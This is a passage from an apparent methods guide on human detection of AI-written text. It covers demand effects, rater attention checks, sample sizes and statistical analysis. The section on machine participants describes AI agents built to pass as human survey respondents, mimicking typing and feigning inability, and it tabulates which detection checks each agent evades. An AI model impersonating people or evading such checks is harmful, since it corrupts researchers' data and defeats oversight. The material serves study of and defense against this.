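| Target shown alone: identifies it | 90% | 70% |

A witness who guesses from a line-up of six picks the culprit one time in six. Halving the number of guesses therefore halves the false identifications but lowers the correct ones by only about three percentage points. Malpass and Devine split 100 witnesses over four conditions, which was too few to detect so small a drop.

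With two essays, half of all guesses are right, so the same warning lowers correct answers by 10 points, compared with 20 points for single essays. Two-sided wording should therefore lower the hit rate in a "spot the machine" study, although it barely changes the hit rate in line-ups. The judge has lost no ability, because all the missing hits were lucky guesses.

The percentages are invented, and the model is related to the old correction for guessing, which fails to separate skill from bias. The model still helps show why the number of options matters. The bell-curve model also predicts some lost hits.

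To measure how a warning affects readers of AI text, a researcher can randomly assign judges to different instructions and give them all the same mix of human and machine essays. One group might be told that some of the essays came from an AI system, and another that some, all or none of them did. A third could simply grade the essays and learn about the AI only afterwards. This group would need a space to note concerns, because a direct question about authorship would itself be a warning. For each group, the researcher should report hits and false alarms separately.

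### An exam whose markers did not know

A study at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023 came close to the third condition, but without the comparison groups. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) used 33 fake student accounts to submit GPT-4's answers to five take-home psychology exams. They pasted in the exam questions and submitted the output almost unaltered. The markers, who did not know about the study, graded 63 of these scripts among 1,134 from real students.

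The markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, or 6%. This counts flags for any kind of poor practice, and only two of the four mentioned AI. Scarfe and colleagues report that 94% of AI submissions went undetected. That figure fairly describes how the examination system performed, but it is a poor measure of whether the markers could tell AI answers from students' answers.

To begin with, the detection results cover only the AI scripts, so the 6% is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. The markers' sensitivity could have been almost anything:

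| If markers flagged this many of the 1,134 real scripts | False-alarm rate | d′ | Expected score in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.60 | 87% |
| 11 | 1% | 0.81 | 72% |
| 72 | 6.3% | 0 | 50% |

In the first row, markers who missed 94% of the AI scripts would be very good at picking the AI script out of a pair. Even an exact count of flags on real students' scripts would leave some doubt, because a flag could be correct if the student had used AI. Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some students did.

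The markers also had a different job. They were grading answers against a marking scheme, and flagging an answer meant reporting a student for possible misconduct, which takes more than a vague impression. A marker might have thought "this sounds like ChatGPT" but given the script a good mark without reporting it, and the study would not have recorded that suspicion.

The markers already had some reason to suspect AI use. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and colleagues had discussed it in meetings. The guidance on misconduct told markers to look out for work that seemed "too good to be true", covered material from outside the course or cited references that didn't fit the argument. Some had even put exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with ones they suspected. But nobody had told them that there were definitely AI scripts in the pile. Moderation may have been little help,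 since moderators looked at a random selection plus the scripts that had failed or been flagged, and the AI scripts mostly earned good grades.

In the two-party Turing test from 2024, where the judges were on the alert for AI, they labelled GPT-4 "AI" in 46% of conversations. They also gave that label to 33% of real people. At that rate, the markers would have reported about 370 of the 1,134 real students. The gap between the earlier 6% and this 46% doesn't measure the effect of a warning, because the judges and the material differ too much. Some of the gap must also arise because a false accusation has few consequences in a game.

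The exam study is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI, because GPT-4 is several generations old, but it is still just as useful as evidence about method. An unannounced test measures what an institution catches in practice, which a laboratory test can't do. Researchers who run one should count accusations against real people as carefully as they count the AI work that was flagged.

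### Accusations that nobody asked for

Some book reviewers suspect AI authorship without a researcher prompting them. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers on Amazon. A language model scored each review for whether the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) passed the threshold. On inspection, in two of the 38, the reviewer had made no such claim.

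Suspicion appeared in 13 of 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI, and all 13 were about just three titles. In every other category the share was below 6%, though never zero, and gardening had the second highest. Some gardening reviewers cited concrete evidence, such as pictures that looked AI-generated or an author who didn't seem to exist. Elsewhere, reviewers often used the accusation to call a book bland. Seven of the 36 real accusations included no evidence.

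Dibia compared reviews that complained strongly of shallow content. Of those about books in three AI-related categories, 13.0% also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those about history, self-help or gardening books. A book's subject may suggest AI as an explanation to a disappointed reader, much as the question does to a participant in an experiment. But books about AI may also contain more AI-written text. Reviewers were also more suspicious of self-published books, which fits this second explanation, but Dibia treats the matter as unresolved.

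The 4.4% is neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows who wrote most of the books. It also doesn't estimate how many readers were suspicious, because Dibia sampled the critical reviews that other customers had found most helpful, and a reader who suspects AI but enjoys the book may never mention it.

Two of the accusations are certainly wrong, because they appear in reviews from 2024 and 2025 of books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Such books are natural catch trials. A larger study could measure the false-alarm rate for unprompted suspicion by collecting recent reviews of many older books and counting how often readers blame AI for text that a person must have written. Comparing older books about AI with older books about gardening would then show how much of the suspicion comes from the subject alone.

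### The other people in the room

In a conversation study, the human items are people with their own ideas about what the researchers want. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, Hill points out that discussions of the test rarely specify what the hidden human should do, including whether they may lie, refuse to solve a sum or sulk, and whether they can win or lose. Turing thought that truthful answers were probably the best strategy, but Hill doubts that a person with something to win would stick to them. If the instructions vary between tests, the standard the machine has to meet varies too.

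People don't always try to seem human. In 2023 AI21 Labs ran "Human or Not?", an online game in which more than two million people chatted for two minutes with a bot or another player and then guessed which it was. Many players pretended to be bots to see how their partner would react. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages.

Players correctly identified 60% of bots and 73% of people, which gives a d′ of 0.87 and a slight reluctance to say "bot" (c = 0.18). They mistook the other 27% of people for bots, and some of those people were presumably pretending to be bots. If one person in ten was pretending and succeeded 60% of the time, the false-alarm rate for everyone else would be 23% and d′ would be 0.98, so the pretence would have made players look worse at recognising bots than they were.

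This stopped working as players gained experience, because they learned to take obviously robotic behaviour as a sign of a human fooling around. So the same phrase could suggest a bot to a player in their first game and a human in their tenth. A researcher who pools all the games would miss this change.

The remedy is to give hidden humans written instructions and publish them. "Answer as you normally would, and don't pretend to be a machine" suits a study of everyday conversation. "Try to convince the judge that you are human" suits a contest, and is fairer if the machine has been told to do the same. Some people will ignore either instruction. Someone who doesn't know the verdicts can read the transcripts and mark the humans who seem to have been pretending to be machines, and the analyst can then report results with and without them. Dropping only the humans who were judged to be machines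 would artificially lower the false-alarm rate.

People who alternate between judging and being judged, as in the three-party test by Jones and Bergen, may also learn from one role how to play the other. A participant who has just asked about the weather to catch a machine is prepared when the next judge asks the same thing. Random ordering spreads this effect across the machines being tested but doesn't remove it.

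Judges may behave differently if they know someone is watching them, but cameras made little difference to miss rates in Miyazaki (2015), *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*. In that study, 100 students looked for tools among pictures of other objects, once with two video cameras on them and once without. They were told that a stranger would analyse the recordings. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, the students missed 33% of the tools without the cameras and 31% with them. When half the displays contained a tool, they missed 6.3% without the cameras and 6.0% with them.

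Miyazaki attributes the improvement to a lower cut-off, since c fell significantly and d′ did not rise significantly. The evidence for this is thin. False alarms showed no overall increase, and d′ was slightly higher with the cameras in all three conditions (p = 0.068), so the students may also have looked a little more carefully. Either way, the effect was small, with the cameras moving c by about 0.05, compared with about 1 for making tools rare. Being watched might matter more when the answer is an accusation that the onlooker could disapprove of, but searching for a hammer can't test that.

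### How large are demand effects?

Large experiments suggest that participants help researchers confirm their hypotheses much less than Orne feared. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 participants. In one, people chose between news stories from outlets that favoured one party or the other. Before each experiment, some participants received a hint about its purpose or a plain statement of what the researchers expected to find. Neither reliably changed the results.

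Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased one experiment's effect by 14 percentage points and another's by five, though the second increase was only borderline significant. In samples from a survey company, even the bonus had no detectable effect.

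de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They deliberately pushed participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted, in 11 standard tasks from economics, to see how far behaviour could move. The resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they take to mean that typical demand effects are modest.

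One objection is that inattention explains the result, since people can't act on a hypothesis they haven't noticed. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses this suggestion, which it credits to Sood. Mummolo and Peterson partly agree, and count inattention among the reasons demand effects are rare. Many of their participants couldn't pick out the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. This explanation would do little to reassure a researcher whose study needs attentive judges.

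"Spot the machine" studies call for more caution than typical survey experiments. A participant in a typical survey experiment sees only one version of a question and has to guess what the other group saw, while a judge of essays sees the whole task and is asked on every trial to look for machine writing.

Mummolo and Peterson also tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between two groups, which a general pull towards "machine" would leave unchanged. Suppose that taking part in a study about AI makes judges say "machine" 15 percentage points more often, for machine essays and human essays alike. The difference between the two kinds of essay stays the same, so a test of this sort would find no demand effect. Yet the false-alarm rate might have risen from 10% to 25%, and a headline figure for how often people wrongly accuse students would be much too high.

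The survey evidence is therefore reassuring for a study that compares two models, or two ways of training judges, under identical instructions, but much less so for a study that reports a single rate of accusation. The bonus result is also a warning, since it shows that some online workers will give the desired answers when they know them and are rewarded for giving them. Paying judges for each machine they catch, with no penalty for false alarms, creates both conditions.

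### Wording, closing questions and debriefing

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem in economics. For judges of AI output, much of the good design is a matter of wording:

| Where | Leading | More neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment notice | "Can you spot the AI?" | "Read short essays and answer questions about them" |
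| Question about one essay | "Is this AI-generated?" | "Who wrote this: a person or an AI system?" |
| Question about two essays | "Which one did a machine write?" | "For each essay, who wrote it: a person or an AI system?" |
| Request for reasons | "What gave the machine away?" | "What led you to your answer?" |

Half of the judges should see "a person" first and half "an AI system". If some trials contain no machine, the instructions should say so, and repeating this halfway through will help judges who have forgotten. In a standard forced choice, the instructions still have to say that each pair contains one machine. No wording is wholly neutral, since mentioning AI brings it to mind. To study unprompted suspicion, researchers should first ask an open question about the essay and leave authorship until the judges have finished all the essays.

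At the end of the study, the researcher should ask what the participant thought it was about. Orne warned that both sides have reasons to avoid an honest answer. The participant doesn't want to spoil the study by knowing too much, and the researcher doesn't want to lose the data. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". A question such as "You didn't realise that both essays were by students, did you?" invites the participant to say no even if they did realise.

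It is better to start with "What do you think this study was about?" and to encourage anyone who answers "I don't know" to guess. More specific questions can follow, such as "Did anything about the essays or the instructions seem odd?" and "When did you first think so?" An online form should put these on separate pages without a back button, so that participants can't change earlier answers after seeing later questions. It should also say that no answer will affect payment. An interviewer should not know how the participant judged the essays.

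A judge may still form a theory only when asked for one, perhaps from the answers just given. Orne checked for this by showing the procedure to a separate group from the same population, who did not do the task, and asking what they thought the experimenter hoped to find. For an essay study, 20 or 30 people could read the instructions and a few sample pages. If most of them guess that the study is meant to show that people can't recognise AI, the wording needs work before the real judges read it.

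The researcher should decide in advance what to do with participants who guessed what the study was testing. The safest course is to report the results both with and without them, so readers can see how much excluding them changes the results.

Anyone the study misled should learn afterwards what was hidden and why. Scarfe and colleagues invited the markers to two meetings, chaired by the head of their department, where they explained the covert scripts and asked for comments. The markers were supportive, and none had known about the study. Such a meeting is a good way to show that the institution takes responsibility, but it is a poor place to find out who had suspected something, so researchers should ask about that privately beforehand. In a conversation study, the hidden humans also need an explanation, particularly if they might hear that a judge took them for a machine.

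## Checking judges with items whose answer is known

A study may find that people can't tell human writing from machine writing because the difference is too small to notice, or because the judges weren't really reading. Either would produce a d′ near zero. Careless judges also hide the skill of the rest. If half of the judges have a d′ of 1 and the other half click at random, their pooled answers give a d′ of 0.48.

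The same arithmetic limits how much of a low d′ carelessness can explain. If a study reports a d′ of 0.1 and a critic believes that attentive judges would have reached 1, the critic has to assume that about 90% of the judges clicked at random, which is hard to believe of most samples. Still, known-answer items can provide evidence of attention, which is better than arguing about what is believable. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, ELIZA provided this evidence for whole groups of judges, but researchers usually also want to know which individual judges to trust.

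### What each kind of check detects

| Check | Example | Who can pass without care | Who can fail despite care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy machine item | An essay with a chatbot's apology left in | Someone who always answers "machine" | Someone who has never used a chatbot |
| Instruction check | "Choose 'strongly disagree' here" | Someone who reads the questions but skims the essays | Someone who misreads one line |
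| Repeated item | The same essay again, 20 trials later | Someone who always gives the same answer | Someone who finds the essay borderline |
| Damaged item | A text with a planted error, shown as well as the original | Someone who scores at random, half of the time | Someone who overlooks a small error |

Repeated items are a poor way to identify careless judges when the task is hard. If a judge has a d′ of 1 and a cut-off at the midpoint, and forms an independent impression of an essay at each reading, they will give the same answer on only 57% of repeats, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. Real judges are probably more consistent, because some of the variation comes from differences between essays and some judges remember their earlier answer. Repeats are more useful for measuring how noisy the whole group's judgements are.

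Easy machine items need easy human items beside them, or a judge who always answers "machine" will pass. Easy human items are harder to find because few details can prove that a photograph is real, whereas a six-fingered hand shows that an image is AI-generated. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of AI-generated images and real photographs from more than 50,000 visitors to a website. Accuracy was 99% on the most obvious AI image but only 92% on the most obvious photograph.

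A question about content, such as "What was the last essay about?", avoids this difficulty. The answer is known whoever wrote the essay, and a judge can get it right without being able to tell whether a machine wrote it.

### How translation researchers check their raters

Machine translation researchers have long used deliberately degraded translations to check their raters, who typically score each translation from 0 to 100. In a design associated with Yvette Graham and colleagues, the items include degraded translations and exact repeats, and the researchers drop raters who don't score the degraded versions lower.

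Even careful raters sometimes fail these checks. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Tom Kocmi, Vilém Zouhar and colleagues planted one extra error in some translations and had raters score both versions. The average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6, so the raters as a group clearly noticed the damage. But the original scored higher in only 86% of cases, and raters marked the planted error only 56% of the time. With MQM, an older method that calculates the score from the errors marked, the original scored higher in 78% of cases.

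The pass rate was lower still in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024). Raters met 12 damaged items for every 100 translations and passed about 65% of these checks, or 69% when an AI system had already suggested errors for them to review. Rates like these make it hard to tell which raters to drop. Suppose that a rater must score the original higher in at least nine of 12 comparisons:

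| Rater's chance of passing each check | Chance of passing at least nine of 12 |
|---|---|
| 86% | 93% |
| 65% | 35% |
| 50% (random scores) | 7% |

The rule works well if honest raters pass 86% of checks. If they pass 65%, it drops about two-thirds of them.

The checks can also change how people work. In the AI-assisted study, the system was set up not to flag the planted errors. In documents right after such a check, raters accepted 73% of the AI's suggestions, a lower rate than in other documents. Apparently they had noticed that the system could miss errors and had come to trust it less. Easy machine essays may also affect later judgments, so it is worth spreading them out and varying their position.

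WMT, the main yearly conference and competition in machine translation, left damaged items out of its 2025 evaluation because they were costly and unreliable. Instead, each annotator completed the same control task once, so that analysts could estimate how harsh and how reliable each person was. Agreement between annotators on this task ranged from a correlation of 0.17 for English-to-Maasai translation to 0.96 for English-to-Egyptian Arabic. A shared task is good for finding a rater who differs from everyone else, but when nobody agrees, it can't show whether the raters were careless or the texts were hard to judge.

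WMT (2026) planned to use a new tool called Pearmut for its 2026 evaluation and left the exact procedure to be specified later. Pearmut supports both tutorials and attention checks (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026). A rater who gets a tutorial item wrong sees a warning and can't continue until the answer is right. An attention check records the result without alerting the rater, who receives an "accept" or "reject" code at the end. Silent checks suit "spot the machine" studies better, because raters would learn from the warnings what machine text looks like.

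Zouhar and Kocmi also used known answers to test a whole evaluation. They had a model produce three sets of translations with increasing numbers of errors, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. Ten raters gave the sets average scores of 95, 69 and 33. A researcher studying essays can similarly include machine text at two or three levels of difficulty. If judges identify more of the easy texts, a low score on the hard ones is unlikely to be due to inattention alone.

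Crowdsourcing platforms insert gold items, whose answers are already known, into paid work, a practice that David Oleson and colleagues described in 2011. Workers can learn to recognise these items, particularly when there are few of them. If a project has 20 gold items and each batch of work contains four, a worker will see repeats by the sixth batch at the latest. If nothing else in the project repeats, the worker can then tell which items are checks and answer only those carefully. Researchers should therefore keep making new checks, limit how many batches one person can do, and make the checks look like ordinary items in length and layout.

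### How strict to be

A careful judge sometimes clicks the wrong button. If such a judge gets each check right 95% of the time, the chance of passing four in a row is 0.95⁴, or 81%, so a rule that allows no mistakes drops 19% of careful judges. Someone who guesses passes four two-way checks 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Using more checks and allowing a mistake works better:

| Rule | Careful judges dropped | Guessers kept |
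|---|---|---|
| Four checks, no mistakes | 19% | 6% |
| Four checks, one mistake allowed | 1% | 31% |
| Eight checks, no mistakes | 34% | 0.4% |
| Eight checks, one mistake allowed | 6% | 4% |
| Eight checks, two mistakes allowed | 1% | 14% |

Suppose that 80 of 100 recruits are careful, with a d′ of 1, and the other 20 guess. Without exclusions, the pooled d′ is 0.79. Using four checks and allowing no mistakes raises it to 0.98 but excludes 15 careful judges. Using eight checks and allowing one mistake raises it to 0.99 and excludes only five. Each judge then has to answer four more items, which adds little work if the items are short. Using four checks and allowing one mistake still raises d′ to 0.92, because it removes most of the guessers.

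These figures assume that careless people pick each answer equally often. Someone who answers "human" to everything will pass every check on a human item, so half of the checks should be human items or questions about content. The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, but a judge who has misunderstood the buttons will fail every check, however carefully they read.

### Dropping judges for lacking the skill under study

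An exclusion rule can raise the score even if every judge is attentive. Suppose half the judges get 60% of ordinary essays right and the other half get 77%, for an average of 69%. A researcher adds four "easy" machine essays, which the better judges recognise 90% of the time and the weaker ones 70% of the time, and drops anyone who misses one. This keeps 66% of the better judges but only 24% of the weaker ones, and the average of those who remain is 72%. The study now overstates how good people are at the task because the rule removed judges for being bad at it.

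Kamali and colleagues risked biasing their results by excluding participants who failed to recognise one clearly AI-generated image. Some of those people were presumably not paying attention. Others may have looked closely without knowing what to look for, and they belong in an estimate of how well the public recognises AI-generated images. The bias is probably small when the check is very obvious.

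Kamali and colleagues also dropped images that participants judged with more than 90% accuracy, because they wanted to study ambiguous ones. This removed 68 AI images but only four photographs, so it lowered measured accuracy mainly for AI images. The reported accuracies of 76% for AI images and 74% for photographs therefore apply to difficult images, and someone browsing the web might recognise a larger share of AI images.

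The safest exclusion rules are based only on attention, such as removing judges who get questions about the essay's content wrong or who answer in less time than anyone needs to read it. The researcher should fix any exclusion rule before seeing the results and report the scores with and without the excluded judges. The exclusions hardly matter if they raise d′ from 0.2 to 0.25, but if they raise it to 0.9, readers need to know exactly who was removed.

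### How much the choice of judges matters

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) wanted the most skilled judges so that they could find the upper limit of human detection. They used 300 English non-fiction articles of under about 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Judges read the articles in five batches of 60, in random order, without knowing that the human and model articles were matched.

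For every article, the judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, highlighted the clues and wrote a paragraph of explanation. These paragraphs also served as an attention check, since they are hard to write without reading the article.

Five people judged the first batch. Four didn't use language models for writing, and they performed near chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and got almost everything right. To find more people like the fifth, Russell and colleagues recruited ten editors and writers who often used language models, and gave them five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the first batch. Four of those five reached the required 54 out of 60. These four and the original high scorer became the "experts".

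| Judges and articles | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-users, GPT-4o | 57% | 53% | 0.11 |
| Five experts, GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Five experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 2.8 |
| Five experts, GPT-4o paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 3.4 |
| Five experts, o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 2.7 |
| Five experts, o1-pro told to avoid typical AI style | 74% | 7% | 2.1 |

(The d′ values come from group averages and are rough. Russell and colleagues give the false-alarm rates in the first two rows as 52.5% and 3.3% in one place and 51.7% and 4.0% in another. The experts' individual results match 3.3%.)

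The non-users had read the articles and written about each one, so carelessness can't explain their score. They misunderstood how machines write, treating any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expecting people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines. They were also confident in their answers. On average they rated their confidence 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the experts. A study that recruited only people like them would have concluded that GPT-4o's articles were indistinguishable from journalism.

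The experts' scores on the first batch partly reflect selection, because Russell and colleagues chose them for scoring at least 90% on those same articles. The other four batches contained new articles, so the high scores there are better evidence of skill. They don't show that frequent users in general are this good, since six of the ten recruits failed the screening even though they also used language models often. The five-article test was also imprecise. Someone who got such difficult articles right 70% of the time would fail it almost half of the time, and a guesser would pass it 19% of the time.

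Passing a test on one model also didn't guarantee success on the next. One expert caught 87% of the articles in the first batch but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none of those written to avoid typical AI style. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Without this expert, the average hit rates in the last two rows would be 95% and 93%. Judges who passed a check made with an older model may need a new check before they judge a newer one.

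A majority vote of the five experts misjudged only one of the 300 articles. Much of this accuracy came from combining their judgments. If the experts had made their individual mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been wrong about once in 300 articles. A school that can pay five such people to read each suspicious essay might approach that accuracy on similar material, but a single teacher can't, even one as skilled as the average expert.

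### When the participant is a machine

AI agents, which are language models connected to software that can click and type in a web browser, can pass attention checks meant to admit only attentive people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent from OpenAI's o4-mini that was given a new age, education and background for each run and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The agent took 20 published attention checks 300 times each and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

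Some researchers therefore reverse the attention check by asking for something that is easy for a model but nearly impossible for most people. Westwood tried six such requests, including solving a calculus problem, writing code in the programming language FORTRAN and quoting the US Constitution exactly. A participant who succeeds is probably a machine. But an agent can pretend to be unable, and Westwood's agent declined 97.7% of the time. The most effective request was the calculus problem, which the agent attempted in 12% of runs. All six requests together would have exposed the agent in at most 14% of runs.

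Westwood had refined the agent's instructions on questions of this kind, so an agent with a less careful owner might be detected more often. The result shows that these checks can do little against someone who expects them.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested a wider range of checks on nine agents. Each completed the same survey 40 times. Three agents were fully open and ran on the researchers' own computer, two combined a commercial model with open software, and four were closed commercial products. The table gives the share of runs that each check caught:

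| Check | Open (3) | Mixed (2) | Closed (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a cut-off part of the page | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Record of attempts to paste text | 0% | 0% | 100% for two, 0% for two |
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visit looks | 8–30% | 0% | 100% for two, 60% and 0% for the others |
| Invisible box that only software would tick | 50–70% | 80–95% | 3–100% |
| Picture that merely resembles an optical illusion | 8–43% | 0–23% | 0–25% |
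| Direct question about AI use | 0% | 0–40% | 0–8% |

No single check caught all nine agents, but each agent failed at least one of the first three checks on every run, so those three together would have caught all 360 runs. However, Rilla and colleagues did not adjust the agents to avoid the checks, and someone who read this table could do so.

These percentages are hit rates, and a researcher also needs to know how many real people fail the same checks, for example because they wrote an answer elsewhere and pasted it in. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 participants are agents, and that a set of checks catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the people. Only a third of the roughly 30 flagged participants are then agents. Looking at the flagged participants' other answers is better than dropping them automatically.

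Rilla and colleagues also compared the agents' answers with those of 3,242 people. The agents' typed text differed from human text far more than their ratings or timing did, so Rilla and colleagues recommend keeping open questions and analysing the answers. However, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but fell towards chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several behavioural clues raised the average chance of ranking an AI response above a human one by 14 percentage points over the best detector.

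The two findings are compatible. Rilla and colleagues measured the distance between the average agent and the average person, and two groups can have very different averages even when many of their members are hard to tell apart. Open answers may therefore be enough to detect that a sample contains agents, but not to identify them reliably.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as coming from agents, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, which had correctly identified all 125 AI-completed surveys in a test. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up different risks. Cost may soon stop deterring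 people from using agents, since one of the mixed agents cost $0.04 per survey, while the human participants had received £0.75.

How much AI agents among the judges distort a "spot the machine" study depends on how well they judge. In the study by Russell and colleagues, GPT-4o with a simple prompt correctly identified all of its own articles and mislabeled 10% of the human-written ones as AI. If 16% of a study's judges were agents like that and the people were all guessing, the pooled d′ would be 0.36, and the researcher might report that people could spot AI text when none of them could. If only 1% were agents, the pooled d′ would be 0.02.

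Judges who get help from a chatbot are probably a more common problem than AI agents that do the whole task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) collects earlier estimates, including an online survey in which 34% of participants said they had used a language model. A judge who asks a chatbot "Did an AI write this?" can still pass every test for being human. Researchers can ask about such help in the closing questions.

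Some apparent bots are people. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the Association for Psychological Science reports that a researcher named Litman traced many of them to people abroad who spoke little English and answered surveys for money. Such a person may pass a bot detector but struggle to say what an essay was about. A study that needs only a few dozen judges can avoid most of these problems by having them read in a supervised room, without phones or other browser windows.

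## How many trials are needed and how to analyse them

Even an attentive judge may answer too few questions to give a reliable measurement. A judge who reads ten student-written essays and calls none of them machine-written has an observed false-alarm rate of 0%. But a judge who wrongly flags one such essay in ten on average would also make no false alarms in ten essays about a third of the time.

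If the true false-alarm rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − F)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Catch trials, all without a false alarm | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The formula comes from medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses it to warn against calling a treatment harmless because a few patients had no side effects. Above about 30 trials, the rule of three, 3/n, approximates the formula closely enough.

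Measuring a rate takes far more trials than ruling out a high one. To estimate a rate F to within a margin e with 95% confidence, a study needs about 1.96² × F(1 − F)/e² independent trials. For a rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, that is about 460 trials.

A handful of catch trials can screen judges but are too few to measure their bias. Someone who answers "machine" to everything will give four false alarms on four human essays, which a judge with a false-alarm rate of 16% would do less than once in a thousand attempts. But a judge with a rate of 10% will pass all four 66% of the time, and one with a rate of 30% will pass them 24% of the time, so passing all four does little to distinguish these two judges. Estimates of the criterion, c, are even less precise. If a judge catches exactly half of the machine essays and gives one false alarm in ten catch trials, the 95% interval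 for the false-alarm rate, F, runs from 0.3% to 45%, and c could be anything from 0.07 to 1.40.

Sensitivity also needs more answers than people tend to expect. With n machine essays and n human ones, the margin of error for d′ is roughly

1.96 × √{[H(1 − H)/φ(z(H))² + F(1 − F)/φ(z(F))²]/n}

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The balanced judge in the opening section read 50 essays of each kind and had a d′ of 0.51. The margin is 0.50, so that judge might have almost no skill or a d′ of 1. Halving the margin takes four times as many essays.

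### Many answers about the same few essays

Showing a few essays to many judges is the cheapest way to collect thousands of answers. But if one student writes like a chatbot, most judges who read that student's essay will mistake it for AI output, and the researcher learns little more from fifty such mistakes than from ten.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between two judges' answers about the same item. It is 0 if knowing one answer is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if judges always agree. When each item receives m answers, the variance of the overall percentage grows by a factor called the design effect:

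design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent answers that would be equally precise. With a ρ of 0.05, if 50 judges each read the same 20 essays, their 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 290. If ten judges each read the same 100 essays, the effective sample size is about 690. With only 20 essays, it cannot exceed 20/0.05, or 400, however many judges take part.

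A ρ of 0.05 is realistic. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) had 830 people read replies to 18 scenarios from couple therapy. For each scenario, people saw one reply and guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it. The share who guessed right ranged from 33% to 78% across the 36 replies, which implies a ρ of about 0.06 for the therapists' replies and 0.04 for ChatGPT's.

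Hatch and colleagues report that people recognised therapists 5 percentage points more often than ChatGPT, with an interval of 3.2 to 6.7. That interval applies only to the 18 scenarios in the study. Treating them as a sample of all the scenarios the researchers might have written widens it to about −3 to 13, so the difference might disappear or reverse with a new set.

Answers from the same judge are correlated too, because some judges are more skilled or more suspicious than others. The usual remedy is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much judges and items vary and widens the intervals accordingly. When judges see one essay at a time, a convenient version is a probit regression of the answer "machine" on the type of essay, coded +½ for machine and −½ for human, with random effects for judges and essays. The slope is d′ and the intercept is −c. Ideally, the slope should also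 vary between judges, since they differ in skill.

Many studies include random effects for participants or for items, but not both. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) analysed 2,016 guesses by 126 Czech readers about whether poems were by people or AI. The model had random effects only for readers, so its uncertainty estimates account for the choice of readers but not the choice of poems.

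A simpler alternative is to resample whole groups of related items. In the study of language models as judges, Laubrock grouped each human text with all the AI texts derived from it and calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing groups at random. The number of independent groups limits the precision, and the 103 newspaper segments came from only 14 articles.

### Tabach's result recalculated

In Tabach's test, where judges chose between essays by writers who all had a chatbot, the warned writer's essay won 54.13% of 1,999 choices. A test that treats the choices as independent gives p = 0.0002. But there were only 41 essays, each appearing in about 98 choices. If the correlation between choices that share an essay (ρ) is 0.05, the design effect is about 5.8, which gives an effective sample near 340 and a p-value near 0.13.

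Even that is too generous, because each choice involves two essays and either of them can make answers alike. The correlation has to count twice, which changes the design effect to 1 + 2(m − 1)ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Effective number of choices | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,999 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 680 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 290 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 190 | 0.26 |

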